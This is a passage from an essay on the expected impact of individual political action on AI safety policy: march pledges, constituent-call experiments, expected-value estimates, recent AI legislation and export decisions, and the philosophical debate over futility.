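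The condition doesn't guarantee that she will make a difference. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, tells potential signers that "you can be sure your presence will count". They can be sure the march will be large, but if 130,000 people sign, it would go ahead without any one of them.

With the total so far from the target, a new signature is useful mainly because it may encourage others. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, the page's designer appealed for signers when the count was 711, hoping to pass 1,000, the point at which newcomers might start to believe the march could happen. The pledge removes the risk of marching alone, but people may still wait for others to sign first.

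Commenters on that appeal disagreed about how large the march should be. One proposed starting with a march of 10,000, citing Moscow in 2011, where a first big rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people led to one about twice as large. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and would use up favors that organisers would rather ask of famous people only once. Another commenter said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000. Someone else pointed out that Greta Thunberg's school strike began with one person, but admitted that nobody hears about the lone protesters who fail.

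Some pledgers may also fail to turn up. The organisers aim to give at least a month's notice, but one commenter expected to be free on fewer than half of all possible days. If only half the pledgers came, 50,000 people would march out of 100,000 who had pledged.

Companies can make conditional pledges too. Protesters who marched from OpenAI's San Francisco office to Anthropic's in July 2026 wanted the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A lab that made this promise would not risk pausing alone while its rivals overtook it. But a single refusal would keep the promise from taking effect. If five labs each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all five agreeing would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Raising one lab's chance to 90% would raise the overall chance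 to about 37%, so an employee who could do that would make a large expected difference.

### What does a phone call do?

Experiments have tested how much a few constituents can influence legislators. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a Michigan experiment in which Bergan and Rick Cole randomly chose which state legislators would get calls from constituents in favor of a bill. Those who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* reports that in an earlier experiment, emails to New Hampshire legislators raised support for smoke-free workplaces by about 20 percentage points.

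Legislators in both experiments received few messages. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online article that compares them, gives an average of three messages per legislator in New Hampshire. In Michigan, legislators got 22, 33 or 65 calls, and those who got 65 responded slightly less than the others, although the experiment was too small to detect such differences reliably. If 22 calls raise support by 12 percentage points, the average effect is about half a point per call. But if 65 calls do no more than 22, the last 43 add nothing. A caller may therefore have far more effect than the average if they are among the first to call about a neglected bill, and far less if many others are calling too.

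Calls may work partly because legislators often don't know what their constituents think. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who got the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. So accurate information about public opinion can also lose a campaign votes in districts where the public disagrees with its position.

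All these experiments took place in state legislatures. A New Hampshire state representative has about 3,500 constituents and a member of Congress about 760,000, so three emails to Congress are unlikely to have the same effect.

### From a call to a lower risk

To estimate what a call adds to AI safety, a citizen can multiply three numbers. They are the chance that her call tips the campaign to win over a legislator, the chance that the legislator's vote tips the law, and the amount by which the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the first is 1 in 200, close to the Michigan average. Say the state senate is closely divided, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that one vote decides the bill, and the law would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by one in a million. Then:

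1/200 × 1/20 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 4 billion

The expected benefit is two lives saved. The last two figures are invented, and the third is close to a pure guess. If all three are ten times too high, the result falls by a factor of 1,000, to 0.002 lives. At $5,000 per life, that is still as good as giving $10 to one of the best charities, a reasonable return for ten minutes on the phone.

The second number must be the chance that the vote is decisive *given* that the call changes it. If the legislator can be persuaded only when the bill is already popular, her vote will probably be surplus, just as California's electoral votes usually are. The third number could be negative. A badly written law might burden careful developers and help careless ones, so a caller who is only 60% sure a law is good should discount its value as heavily as a voter who is 60% sure about a candidate.

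None of the three steps has to be all-or-nothing:

| Step | All-or-nothing version | Graded version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a legislator | One call changes her mind | Each call makes her a little more likely to vote yes |
| Her vote on the law | Her vote decides whether it passes | Her vote may also save a clause or impress the governor |
| The law's effect on risk | The law prevents a catastrophe or does nothing | Stricter rules prevent more harm, or delay it for longer |

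For example, suppose the legislator's vote also has a 1 in 10 chance of saving a clause that provides a fifth of the law's benefit, in cases where the bill would pass anyway. This adds 1/50 to the 1/20 in the second step, which raises the call's value from two lives to 2.8.

A call can have the same expected effect when support jumps at one unknown call as when it rises steadily. If 200 calls raise a legislator's support from 0% to 100%, each call adds half a percentage point on average in either case. But when support rises steadily, a caller doesn't have to worry about calling too late to make a difference.

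### Who decided in 2025 and 2026?

Decisions about AI policy show how much the second step can vary. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. If a single supporter had voted no, the bill would have failed that day. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. A caller who told her about the clause might have changed the result, at least until party leaders found another vote or dropped the clause.

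In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. As many as 48 senators could have switched sides without saving it, so nobody's vote was pivotal. But the decision had been much closer a few days earlier. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could defeat the ban if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it. One Republican critic, Marsha Blackburn, had agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, but then withdrew. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Like the last rioters in Granovetter's square, the last senators joined because so many others already had. Calling one of the few undecided Republicans could have mattered a great deal before the deal collapsed, but by the day of the vote it was too late for a call to almost any senator to make a difference.

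In the states, governors have mattered more than close votes in the legislature. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, both houses passed a similar bill by wide margins in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. One more vote in either legislature would have changed little, because New York's margins were wide and California's legislature, which can override a veto with two-thirds of both houses, hasn't done so for more than forty years. The experts and the governors' own advisers probably had a much better chance of changing whether there was a law and how strict it was.

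A law also has to survive in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If there is a 30% chance that a court will strike a law down before it does any good, everyone who helped to pass it should reduce their estimate of their own expected impact by 30%.

In June 2026, a few officials made decisions about advanced AI without a vote. An executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most capable AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Outsiders can't tell how close these decisions were or which official could have changed them.

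Suppose an adviser had a 1 in 50 chance of changing the export-control decision. That is 1.2 million times an average voter's 1 in 60 million chance of deciding who is president. But deciding the election would affect everything the president does in four years, and the adviser may be easy to replace with someone who would give the same advice. Most citizens can affect such decisions only by helping to choose the president and by leading officials to expect that voters will care about the issue.

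### Is political action as futile as cutting emissions?

Budolfson agrees with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that people have no duty to cut their own emissions but should support better climate policy. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, replies that these positions are inconsistent. One vote has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and a protest would have been just as effective with one protester fewer. If the futility of one person's action excuses a Sunday drive, it also excuses ignoring politics. Gunnemyr made a similar point about campaigning in Sweden. Freiman takes no position on whether futility is an excuse. The argument would also apply to someone who thinks it pointless to boycott an AI company but feels obliged to campaign for AI laws.

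Freiman counts the time it takes to learn which policy is right as part of the effort of supporting it, as he does with voting. In a 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans knew what cap-and-trade was. AI policy is at least as hard to judge as cap-and-trade, and many people interpret the evidence to suit the side they are already on.

Budolfson answers with a thought experiment. A crowd is stampeding and will trample people to death. Anyone who stops running will die, but everyone has a button, and if more than half press theirs, the stampede ends peacefully. Everyone should press the button, though nobody has to stop running. Freiman objects that Budolfson never gives the odds. If one press has only a 1 in 60 million chance of stopping the stampede, and pressing takes a whole Saturday instead of a second, it is doubtful that anyone has to press the button.

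The answer depends on how many people are in danger. Suppose the stampede will kill 1,000 people who would otherwise live another 40 years each. A 1 in 60 million chance of saving them is worth about six hours of life, which easily justifies spending a second but probably not a Saturday. If a million people are in danger, the same chance is worth eight months of life, which easily justifies spending a Saturday.

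Freiman is therefore right about anyone who dismisses both kinds of act just because each will probably change nothing. But two acts that are both very unlikely to change anything can differ greatly in their expected effects. Broome put the expected harm of a drive at $1, while the earlier example put the average value of a vote for a much better president at about $1,250. Freiman compares skipping an informed vote with buying gum instead of a lottery ticket for an environmental charity, but a lottery ticket is usually worth less than its price, while a vote can be worth many times what the voter gives up to cast it.

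Voting also differs from driving in pre-emption. Other drivers would soon cross the threshold anyway, but nobody can break a tie after election day. This part of Budolfson's answer to the tipping-point argument therefore doesn't carry over to voting, although Freiman says the answer works there too. Freiman carries over Budolfson's other claim, that people may ignore a tiny risk of a great harm when they have something pleasant to do. That claim faces all the usual objections to ignoring small probabilities.

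Nye and colleagues conclude from their proportionality requirement that people should spend more time lobbying decision-makers and getting out the vote in close elections, and less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media. For a supporter of AI safety laws, that could mean finding out which legislators are undecided and calling them before the other 65 callers do.
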